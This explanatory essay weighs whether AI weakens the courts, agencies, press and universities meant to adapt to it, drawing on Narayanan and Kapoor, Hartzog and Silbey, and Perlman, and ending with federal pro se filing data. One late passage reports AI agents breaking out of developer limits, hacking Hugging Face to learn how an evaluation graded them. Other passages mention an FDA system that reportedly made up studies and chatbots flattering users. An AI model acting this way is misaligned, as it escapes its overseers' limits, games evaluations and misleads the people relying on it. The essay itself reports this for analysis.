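# Does AI Change the Institutions That Are Expected to Adapt to It?

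## How institutions are said to adapt to new technologies

Institutional adaptation is the way a society's courts, legislatures, regulatory agencies, press and markets adjust to a new technology. An institution here is a lasting set of rules, roles and organisations through which a society does a job. For example, a tax agency collects revenue, a court settles disputes, and the press reports the news. When electricity and cars arrived, institutions had few rules suited to these technologies, and they wrote new ones over the following decades.

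Adaptation optimism is the view that institutions can adjust to artificial intelligence (AI) in time, largely because they adjusted to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, which spread into nearly every part of the economy. Many people who are calm about AI hold this view. Its best-known recent statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The main objection is that AI may have reflexive effects, meaning effects on the institutions that are supposed to adapt to it. It may do part of their work, shape the information they rely on and change who has bargaining power over them. A group has bargaining power when it can withhold something, such as work, taxes, votes or services, to make others take its interests into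 account. Reflexive effects can also be helpful.

### The adaptation loop

A society adjusts to a technology in five steps, called the adaptation loop: it notices a harm, agrees on its cause, decides on a rule, enforces the rule, and corrects mistakes. The steps overlap and sometimes happen out of order, but separating them is useful because different institutions do most of the work at each step, and a failure at one step holds up the rest.

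Noticing harms is mainly the job of the press, researchers, and those who receive complaints, such as hospitals, insurers, consumer agencies and lawyers. Even the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, draws its entries from news reports. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a weakness because the selection of news is biased. A harm that no reporter or researcher notices may never enter the loop.

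Scientists, the technical staff of agencies and courts that hear expert evidence help establish agreement on the cause of a harm. This is fairly easy after a transport accident, because investigators can often trace the harm to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done to social media users, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as one reason why regulators acted slowly. They also describe a medical case in which the cause was hard to see. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool had relied on information that came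 too late to be useful for prediction.

Legislatures decide on rules, as do the agencies they empower and, where judges make law through their rulings, courts. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices to which automated trading may have contributed, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The decision can take much longer when it depends on who should bear responsibility. In the first decades of the automobile, for example, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety.

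Agencies, police and courts handle enforcement, and markets help when unsafe firms lose customers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence.

Correction matters because a rule can be wrong as well as late. In the 1990s the US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed backdoors through which it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026. Encryption went on to secure online banking and commerce. Part of the correction came from the courts, which had not made the mistake. When a technology has damaged an institution, the repair may need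 help from another institution that the technology has not changed much.

How fast institutions adapt depends on their capacity, meaning how much of the work that reaches them they can handle well. A new technology tends to open a gap between the problems institutions face and their capacity to handle them. The gap may be a lag, which closes with time, or a lasting shortfall, and people living through it cannot easily tell which. Smoking in Britain looks like a lag. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm, but the number of smokers did eventually fall. Air traffic control is a less encouraging case. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks have become plain, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in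 September 2025.

### An early version of the idea for AI

Bernardi and colleagues made an early attempt to describe what adapting to AI would involve. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and how widely they are used, and ask how the rest of society could change to suffer less harm.

They distinguish this from measures that alter the AI systems themselves, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who may use it. Such measures become less effective as the cost of building a model falls. In 2020 the computing for GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time of the paper, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. Governments cannot easily supervise a growing number of small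 developers, and Bernardi and colleagues doubt that such supervision would be desirable.

Their scheme divides interventions into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write phishing emails tailored to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or more expensive, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details hard to find. Defence lowers the odds that the emails work, through training, warning software and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in, which the company could do by planting misleading documents among the real ones beforehand. For AI-made election propaganda, the remedies they list include a transparent inquiry, which works only where voters trust whoever runs it. They also list a fresh vote in extreme cases, citing precedents in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia.

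To keep such measures up to date, Bernardi and colleagues want society to run a continuous cycle of assessing the risks, assessing the possible responses, and then putting responses in place and measuring whether they work. This is the adaptation loop in fewer steps, with more weight on forecasting harms. They define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle, which is narrower than the usual sense of a society's capacity to limit harm, absorb it and recover from it. On their definition, anything that reduces the capacity of the institutions that run the cycle lowers resilience.

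They are cautious about whether the cycle will run fast enough. They write that success depends on institutional capacity, and that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place. Some damage may also be hard to reverse. For example, mass job losses could lead to political instability that is harder to repair than the layoffs themselves. In one scenario, which comes close to a reflexive effect, institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, the resulting work becomes too hard for people to audit unaided, and the institutions then turn to AI auditors as well. They propose that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from their roles, which assumes that the agencies still make their own decisions.

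### Why slow diffusion might leave time

Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident, and they base this on the speed at which technologies spread. In the September 2025 guide to their essay, they restated their core thesis that a long chain of causes links a gain in AI capability to its effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. In their view, individuals, organisations and policymakers therefore have many points at which to shape the outcome.

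Invention, the first stage, is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, which may require changes in how firms work and in social norms and laws. Narayanan gives an example from programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who build simple apps with it are the early adopters. A stage of adaptation, which he labels "extreme personalization", would come later.

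Narayanan and Kapoor find that something limits the speed of progress at every stage. In the development of methods, researchers tend to herd around popular ideas, and the field neglected neural networks for decades. This limit matters least to their argument, because they say the argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

AI applications improve more slowly where errors can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program for chess and similar games, became better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better software allowed tests in more realistic conditions, and those tests produced better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could not safely expand the tests any faster. Developers may also have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, because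 much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

Use then lags behind access. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor were surprised that, almost a year after OpenAI put its "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These figures are old for this field and describe weaker products than those now on sale, but the distinction between having a tool and relying on it does not depend on them.

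Diffusion has been even slower where the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 kinds of system that predict a person's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make a decision about that person. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Diffusion is slow in these areas mainly because of safety and regulation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems.

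Their central historical case is electrification, for which they draw on the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were, in the phrase they quote, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who installed electric power gained little efficiency until they redesigned the whole layout of the factory around the production line. This required new ways to organise work and control processes, which firms could find only by experiment. Workers gained autonomy and flexibility, and firms changed how they hired and trained them.

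David's case is good evidence that a powerful technology can take decades to transform an economy, which suggests that institutions may have time to adapt. It is weaker evidence that they can use that time. The 40 years measure how long productivity took to rise, and do not show that legislatures and courts spent the time well or that the harms of electricity came as late as the benefits. The factory owners also stood to profit from finding the right layout, while a court or a licensing agency has no comparable reward for reorganising itself.

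For the use of that time, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. They follow the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways to govern an emerging technology. Risk analysis and precaution operate before harm occurs, and both require foresight that nobody has about AI. Liability operates afterwards, but it runs into uncertainty about causes and may deter useful development. Resilience means preparing in advance to limit damage of kinds that no one has predicted in detail. The measures they group under it include:

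- protection for the foundations of democracy;
- technical expertise in government, and transparency requirements for developers;
- early warning systems, reporting of harmful events, and legal protection for whistleblowers;
- competition between AI companies, and several regulators in place of one.

They admit that the last of these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever came about. They hope the others will win agreement even from people who reject their view of AI.

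### What the optimists assume about institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies that established patterns of diffusion should apply, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". This is a reasonable default, but reflexive effects would be such evidence if they turned out to be large and specific to AI.

Slow diffusion and capable institutions are not independent reasons for optimism, though the argument implicitly treats them as if they were. Institutions adapt to new technologies, but they also help slow diffusion, since regulation enforces many of the limits on adoption in high-stakes fields. A regulator that lost much of its capacity would respond later to harms and do less to slow the spread of whatever caused them.

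Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can damage institutions. Their 2025 essay lists the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding, erosion of social trust and pollution of the information that people rely on among the risks of AI. They write that such risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They ask governments to protect the foundations of democracy, "especially those weakened by AI", and name the free press as an example. But the press also does much of the noticing in the adaptation loop, so weakening it makes other harms harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this weakening as one more problem for society to solve. The objection from reflexive effects is that it also affects how well society solves its other problems.

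In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that the ordinary tools of policymaking can work for AI, though governments need to use them faster. He recalls that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media, and he expects AI's transformation to take several decades. On those figures, institutions would still have time to adapt, because a response that begins after ten or fifteen years arrives while the technology is still spreading. That conclusion fails if AI makes institutions slower to respond, or if it can cause serious harm before it has spread widely.

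The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change but thought the risks of AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of the point about risk, agreeing that an attacker can do damage without going through slow organisational adoption. The outcome of misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how resilient the targets are. Poorly defended targets include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

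Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience to restrictions on what AI companies may release. Rivals can match the leading models within months, they argue, so a restriction gains little time unless it becomes ever more intrusive. But resilience requires legislators to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to build early warning systems and get information quickly to those who need it. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think the US federal government is good at this, and they call its record on resilience underwhelming. They say its capacity has suffered from decades of accumulating veto points, where a single actor can block a decision, and from a growing attachment to procedure. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, where people who disagree about AI's dangers largely agree on policy.

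This weakness predates AI, so it is not evidence of a reflexive effect. But it means that institutions start adapting with little capacity, as the leading optimists now acknowledge. They now think institutions can adapt to AI on the condition that governments first get better at ordinary policymaking. In the September 2025 guide, they had already observed that users change their habits slowly but predictably, while the reform of "sclerotic institutions" is much more uncertain.

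### Where the argument and the technology stood in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 for publication in 2027. They have also revised parts of the essay. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) maintained that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

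The larger revision came in September, after several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of the limits their developers had set. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattack. The admission about testing affects the core of their thesis, which placed the risks, and the chances to intervene, at deployment. They also see some support for their view. In terms of the adaptation loop, society noticed the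 agents' behaviour early, while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely.

The systems have kept improving since. By the third week of November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Adoption has gone furthest in software engineering. Narayanan told Persuasion that AI now writes most of the code, but that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, if perhaps a little more slowly than before. Elsewhere, people seem to be adopting AI much as they adopted other technologies. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, remarks to a conference of historians that November, Vinsel (2026) says people are bringing generative AI into their lives in "the most normal way imaginable", even a boring one.

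## The argument that AI damages the institutions meant to govern it

People can adopt a technology in an ordinary way while it changes the courts, agencies and newsrooms around them. The objection to adaptation optimism therefore does not require AI to spread unusually fast. It consists of four claims, which people often make together although each needs different evidence:

1. AI acts directly on the institutions that carry out the adaptation loop.
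2. The net effect is to lower their capacity.
3. The damage comes faster than the institutions can repair it.
4. Earlier technologies did not do this, so their history is no guide to AI.

### What would refute each claim

The claim that AI acts directly on institutions would be false if judges, officials, legislators and reporters hardly used it, and if the filings, applications and comments that reach them were much the same as before. This is the easiest of the claims to establish. An optimist can accept it too, because a technology can change how an institution works without damaging it, as word processors did in the courts.

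The claim about capacity would be wrong if institutions exposed to AI handled the same share of their work well as before, or a larger share. Output alone cannot test this, because the workload may grow faster. If an agency uses AI to answer twice as many applications, but applicants use AI to send three times as many, the agency answers a smaller share than it used to. A fair test would compare similar institutions with and without AI, and count both the work AI does for them and the work it creates for them.

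If several institutions lost capacity and then recovered it while AI use was still growing, that would be evidence against the claim about repair. The claim compares the speed of damage with the speed of repair, so an example of damage cannot support it without evidence of what happened next.

The historical claim would be wrong if an earlier technology had weakened the institutions that regulated it and those institutions had recovered. Railways are an obvious case to check. The claim would also be wrong if an earlier technology had done lasting damage, but that history would not support optimism about AI. The other claims do not depend on this one, because AI could damage institutions beyond repair even if railways had once damaged them too. The historical claim is only a reason to discount the record of past adaptation that optimists rely on.

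### A legal case against AI in institutions

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make the starkest version of the argument. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they contend that the design of AI systems degrades civic institutions and is likely to destroy them. They posted the paper on SSRN, an online archive of research papers, in December 2025 and last revised it there in June 2026, by which time the *UC Law Journal* had accepted it.

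The revised abstract is close to the old one. The ability of institutions to adapt without losing legitimacy is now a "power" instead of a "superpower", "higher education" has replaced "universities", and the relationships that sustain institutions now arise within the organisations that make them up. The conclusion is still that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". Hartzog and Silbey made a more interesting change between two early drafts. They first wrote that AI systems outsource moral choices to machines, and then that people use AI systems to outsource them. The later wording is more accurate, but it makes the damage look less inevitable, because people can decide differently.

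Hartzog and Silbey define an institution as the norms and values that circulate in a field such as medicine, education or law. Hospitals, schools and courts are organisations, which put those norms into practice. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which includes the organisations, and it changes what counts as damage. A court that decides cases faster has improved as an organisation, but the institution has declined, by their definition, if the court's judges stop giving reasons that the losing side can understand.

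In this argument, an institution has a purpose and a hierarchy of roles, so that someone is accountable for each decision. It relies on expertise, which people acquire by working with one another, and it needs enough autonomy to correct itself without outside pressure. People inside and outside it must also believe in its mission and competence. These features allow institutions to adapt. For example, the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, took up birth defects and infant mortality once the polio vaccine had succeeded.

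Hartzog and Silbey explain the threat through "affordances", the properties of an object that encourage some uses and discourage others. A coffee mug, for example, encourages people to lift it to their mouths. In their view, AI encourages people to defer to it, hand tasks to it and do without one another. They apply this to predictive systems such as facial recognition and automated decision systems such as content moderation, as well as to language models. They reject the idea that AI is a neutral tool that bad actors can misuse. In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) summarises their position after an interview as the view that AI does most of this damage while working as intended.

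### Expertise

Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise. Because its output looks accurate, employees give it tasks they would otherwise have learned from, and managers under financial pressure replace some employees altogether. This also makes it harder for an institution to keep its knowledge current. Hartzog and Silbey think the most dependable way to do so is for new employees to learn a job when they take it over and adjust it to new circumstances. They argue that AI cannot do this because it relies only on the past, and a predictive system makes good predictions only if nothing else changes. They take that point from *AI Snake Oil*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also the leading adaptation optimists.

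AI's errors also do damage, because someone has to find and correct them. The US Food and Drug Administration gave parts of its approval process to an AI system called Elsa, which reportedly made up studies. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI undermines an institution whether it is right, because the staff lose skill and standing, or wrong, because others have to make up for the failure.

Put this way, the charge is very hard to test, since no result would count against it. Both effects may be real but smaller than the benefit. If AI catches more errors in a hospital than the staff miss through loss of practice, patients are better off, and the argument leaves out this possibility. The evidence for lost skill is also thin. The main study the paper cites is a survey in which office workers reported how much mental effort they put into tasks when using generative AI. People who put less effort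 into a task have not necessarily become worse at it, although they may in time.

Hartzog and Silbey claim that AI can only look backwards, recombining existing ideas and rarely producing original ones, and they cite a post on the blogging site Medium as their source. This claim will become outdated sooner than the rest of their argument. Their point about handovers does not depend on it, because even a very inventive system would leave a junior official with less practice.

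### Decisions

The next charge is that AI short-circuits decisions by cutting out the moments when people reflect on a choice or object to it. If an insurer uses an AI filter to decide which medical bills to pay, the patient probably learns only that her costs have risen, and cannot tell whether there was a good reason. Somebody has made a rule about who pays, but it is now inside the software, where neither patients nor most of the insurer's staff can see it.

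Hartzog and Silbey apply this to the state by imagining a citizen who is told she owes $100,000 in back taxes. When she contests the debt, officials tell her that a new AI system has found many like it. They do not know how the system reached the figure, but they assume it is free of bias and calculation errors. She cannot dispute the reasoning, and nobody can say whether the system would treat a similar person the same way.

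This charge is the most relevant to adaptation, because the people who apply a rule are often the first to see that it works badly. A clerk who has to keep refusing deserving applicants under a rule may bend it, complain about it or ask a superior to change it. If software applies the rule, those complaints may never arise. Hartzog and Silbey say that institutions then "ossify", or lose the ability to change. This damages the part of the adaptation loop that corrects mistakes.

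Their best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported American missiles. He disobeyed orders by not passing the warning to his superiors, and it turned out to be false. They argue that AI systems have nothing at stake and no impulse to challenge a decision from above. The case is a good argument for keeping a person between an automated system and a grave decision, but a weaker one against using such systems at all, because Petrov's institution had already automated the warning and still kept someone who could doubt it.

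In a footnote that complicates the charge further, Hartzog and Silbey credit the legal scholar Ari Waldman with the idea that AI may shift human judgement more than it replaces it. Decisions would be made earlier, when the system is designed, and by people who know about code rather than healthcare. If so, a legislature could in principle require agencies to publish the design choices and hear objections before the system goes into use. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson have proposed conditions of roughly this kind. They would allow AI into a bureaucracy only if clear human lines of accountability remain, staff can verify that the system works, and it does not hinder the bureaucracy's legitimacy or stewardship. They think AI could make an administration more transparent on those terms.

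Hartzog and Silbey answer that such conditions will not last, because people want to make money or finish the job quickly, and everyone would need superhuman willpower to resist the shortcut indefinitely. This is a plausible prediction about how organisations behave, but it depends on incentives, which law can alter. It therefore does not show that the harm follows from the design of AI.

### Isolation

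Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. Someone who asks a chatbot no longer asks a colleague, and the chatbot tends to agree with its users and flatter them. People who get used to this become less able to tolerate disagreement, which is needed both to keep rules stable and to change them.

Hartzog and Silbey take their figures from a survey about "workslop", AI output that looks finished but makes more work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received some, 54% thought the colleague who sent it less creative, 50% less capable and 42% less trustworthy. This shows that people think less of colleagues who send them bad work, but it is unclear how much the AI adds, because the figures include no comparison with bad work that a person wrote unaided. A survey of American schools by the Center for Democracy and Technology is more relevant, since half of the students agreed that using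 AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers.

The paper bases its argument about democracy on the work of the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose book *Bowling Alone* describes the decline of American community life. Putnam argued that a society depends on generalised reciprocity, in which people help others without expecting anything specific in return because they trust that someone will help them later. He also distinguished between voicing grievances and building the coalitions that resolve them. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI makes it easy to produce grievances but contributes nothing to the trust that coalitions need. In the adaptation loop, that would mean more reports of harm and fewer decisions about them. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

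### What the case leaves open

The paper applies the charges to law, higher education, the press and civic life. Universities matter to adaptation because they train the experts who work out what caused a harm. Hartzog and Silbey fear that students will let AI do the work they learn from, that AI will pull writing and research towards the average, and that scholars will favour questions with numerical answers. They also expect trust to decline, and cite students at Northeastern University who objected to a teacher's use of generative AI.

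Their example from government is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. DOGE used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had kept apart to protect privacy and due process. It also automated some roles whose holders might have resisted questionable decisions. This weakened agencies, but politicians who wanted smaller agencies had ordered it. DOGE therefore shows what a hostile government can do with AI, but it is poor evidence that AI weakens institutions whose leaders want to preserve them.

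Hartzog and Silbey argue at length that AI weakens institutions, but they say much less about repair. They write that deploying AI inside an institution "immediately gives that institution a half-life", without giving a rate of decline, and one of their footnotes describes a successful repair. Commercial legal databases, including Lexis, had begun to shape legal education by offering law schools cheap access on condition that the schools trained students on the companies' platforms. Law schools responded by building free public collections of legal materials and helping other institutions do the same.

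The paper's account of history is hard to reconcile with the claim that earlier technologies did not affect institutions. Hartzog and Silbey write that the internet had already flooded journalism with cheap information and that smartphones had already drawn people away from civic life. The decline in civic life that Putnam described began in the 1960s. Hartzog and Silbey treat AI as a much worse case of a familiar problem, so the record of institutions under those earlier technologies is still relevant. They say little about the bargaining power of ordinary people, which a separate argument about gradual disempowerment addresses.

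Their remedies are modest compared with the problem they describe. They dismiss ethics principles, individual consent and risk management as half measures, and want bans on certain practices, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. They also call for electoral reform, less inequality and local action through schools and town governments. Most of these remedies depend on legislatures, which are among the threatened institutions, still working well enough to pass them.

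### Perlman's response and the Jotwell review

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. Indisputably's blog post on the debate, *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, reproduces his abstract. Perlman writes that Hartzog and Silbey never quite say what baseline they use when they claim that AI destroys institutions. He thinks they seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to function, with universities as engines of free inquiry and the press as democracy's watchdog, while real institutions fall well short of that. He argues that an analysis that started from institutions' actual failings might find the risks smaller, and might find that generative AI would reduce some of those failings.

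Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers in *Robby the Robot vs. the Little Platoons*, published in April 2026 in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. He quotes Perlman's most concrete example, people who cannot get a lawyer. For them, the realistic alternative to flawed help from AI is no help at all, rather than the better help a competent lawyer would give.

Perlman is right that the comparison matters, and his question most weakens the claim that AI lowers capacity. It is less fair to say that the paper lacks a baseline, because Hartzog and Silbey explain in another footnote that removing AI from institutions would not necessarily fix them, and that their claim is about what happens when AI is added. The baseline is therefore the same flawed institution without AI. But the paper lacks evidence for that comparison, since nearly all its examples describe harm in places that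 use AI and none describes a similar place that does not.

The question also does little to weaken the claim about repair. An institution that already works badly can still get worse every year, and a smaller decline is enough to make it fail. Perlman does not make a forecast. He regards both "death sentence" and utopia as simplifications, and according to Jotwell he recommends "calibration", which means sorting AI applications by their benefits and the harm they do to institutions.

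Horwitz notes that Perlman's law school is adopting AI enthusiastically and that Perlman disclosed substantial help from the AI model Claude in drafting the response. Neither fact weakens the question. Horwitz sees the underlying disagreement as being about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey's position makes most sense as the precautionary view that a catastrophic and irreversible threat justifies acting before the evidence is complete. Read this way, their case depends heavily on irreversibility, for which they offer the least support.

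Horwitz accepts that institutions have often survived and benefited from new technology, as newspapers did when computers replaced typewriters and typesetting machines. But he thinks anyone who replies this way misses the paper's value, its attention to the social side of institutions: their hierarchies, roles and shared commitments. He calls the charge that AI isolates people "probably most indisputable". The paper's evidence hardly supports that ranking, because the charge about decisions has a clearer mechanism and the one about isolation relies mostly on trends that began before AI.

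Horwitz makes a similar point about hierarchy. In 2020, reporters at the New York Times publicly criticised James Bennet, who ran the separate opinion pages, and the publisher gave way to them and later fired him. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had stopped accepting institutional roles well before generative AI arrived. He compares AI to an accelerant on a house that is already burning. If he is right, some of the decline that people now see in institutions would have happened without AI, and any estimate of AI's effect has to exclude that part.

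The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is thanked for feedback in one draft of the paper, praised it highly but wanted a narrower title. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says the paper's argument applies to current approaches, not to every imaginable kind of AI. He suggested adding the word "Generative", but that would not quite fit because the paper also covers facial recognition and automated decisions. Still, he is right that an argument based on the design of today's systems may not hold for later ones.

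Hartzog and Silbey do not appear to have answered Perlman in writing. The nearest thing to a reply is a March 2026 interview on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). It covered the tension between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its incremental remedies, and the case for building AI tools for particular institutions instead of using general-purpose ones. If a tool designed for one court or newsroom can avoid the damage, the cause is how institutions deploy AI, and the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. The paper's June revision still calls AI a death sentence for institutions.

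### Lag or lasting shortfall

A small model makes the disagreement more precise. Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Let *G* be the gap between the problems that reach an institution and its capacity to handle them. Each year the institution closes a share *a* of the gap, for instance by hiring staff or changing its rules, and AI does new damage *k*:

*G*(next year) = (1 − *a*)*G* + *k*

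Suppose the gap starts at 50 and the institution closes a fifth of it each year (*a* = 0.2). If AI does no damage (*k* = 0), the gap is a lag that shrinks to 40 after one year, 32 after two and about 5 after ten.

If AI adds 4 to the gap every year, the gap is 44 after one year, because the institution has repaired 10 and AI has added 4. The gap keeps shrinking, but more slowly each year, because the institution repairs a fifth of a smaller gap. At 20, the institution repairs 4 a year, exactly as much as AI adds, so the gap stops shrinking. In general, the gap settles at *k*/*a*, where *aG* = *k*. The shortfall lasts even though the institution still repairs the same share of the gap each year.

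AI may also change *a*, the institution's ability to repair itself. If AI does no yearly damage but halves *a* to 0.1, the gap after ten years is about 17 and still closing. If AI instead doubles *a* to 0.4, the gap after ten years is about 0.3. The table adds cases in which both the yearly damage and *a* change.

| Share of gap closed each year (*a*) | Yearly damage from AI (*k*) | Gap after ten years | Level at which the gap settles |
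|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 23 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 43 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The dispute is therefore about the size of *k* and the direction in which AI moves *a*. Adaptation optimists think *k* is small and expect *a* to be about what it was for earlier technologies, or larger if governments improve. Hartzog and Silbey in effect claim that AI raises *k* and lowers *a*. Errors that staff must correct add to *k*, rules that nobody can question any longer reduce *a*, and the loss of expertise probably does both. Perlman objects that nobody has shown whether AI raises or lowers either number, and Horwitz objects that part of *k* existed before AI.

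In this model, only recurring damage can produce a lasting shortfall. If AI quadrupled the gap to 200 overnight and then did no further damage, an institution with *a* = 0.2 would reduce it to about 21 in ten years and eventually close it. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether AI harms an institution once, while people are getting used to it, or again with each new generation of systems. In the first case, *k* falls to zero as diffusion ends, and the shortfall that seemed lasting proves to be a lag.

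The model also shows why people living through the change would struggle to tell whether the gap will close or level off. Suppose one institution repairs slowly and suffers no yearly damage (*a* = 0.1, *k* = 0), while another repairs at the normal rate and suffers some (*a* = 0.2, *k* = 4). Their gaps are about 36 and 35 after three years, and both are close to 30 after five. They separate only later, as the first continues towards zero and the second levels off at 20. A few years of improvement, even at a disappointing pace, are therefore compatible with either outcome.

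To say that AI destroys institutions is a stronger claim than to say it leaves them with a lasting shortfall. In the model, as long as *a* stays above zero and *k* does not grow, the gap settles at some level and the institution carries on in a worse state. The gap can grow without limit only if the yearly damage keeps rising or the institution loses its ability to repair itself. With *a* = 0 and *k* = 4, the gap would reach 90 after ten years and keep growing. The phrase "death sentence" therefore depends mainly on the charge that AI short-circuits decisions, because that is the charge that concerns institutions losing the ability to change.

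The assumption that repair grows in proportion to the gap is also optimistic. An overloaded agency may have to take staff off reform to deal with its backlog, so that a bigger gap leads to less repair. If the agency could repair only 3 a year however large the gap became, damage of 4 a year would make the gap grow forever. But other institutions can help with repair. A legislature can give a struggling agency money, and a court can strike down a bad rule, so the value of *a* for one institution depends partly on how much AI has damaged the others.

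## Courts: more filings, automated drafting and the giving of reasons

In the adaptation loop, courts turn individual harms into general rules and correct other institutions. When someone sues over an injury, a judge has to decide who was responsible and explain why. Later courts apply the same reasoning to similar injuries, and manufacturers and insurers change their behaviour to avoid paying. Courts can also overrule the government, as some have done when agencies automated welfare decisions badly.

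Both jobs depend on written reasons. People who lose a case need to know the reasons before they can appeal, and a later court needs them to tell whether the old case resembles the new one.

US federal courts are already working out how the law applies to AI. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions that involve AI, finds that their number has more than doubled since 2023. The United States has no general federal framework for AI, so judges mostly apply existing law on subjects such as intellectual property and consumer protection. The study describes the result as "piecemeal" governance that leaves some incidents unresolved. But courts have always made liability rules one case at a time, and they can start before a legislature has passed a law. Each case takes time, though, and AI appears to be bringing them more cases.

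### More people suing without a lawyer

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines about 2.8 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers, known as "pro se" plaintiffs, brought 11.33% of these cases before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% afterward. In the last quarter of the data, which ended in September 2025, they brought 22.3%.

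The average number of such cases rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while cases brought by lawyers fell by about 3%. The share had grown by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT, and grew by about three points a year afterwards. The change was large and positive in civil rights cases, close to zero in intellectual property, and negative in immigration and Social Security.

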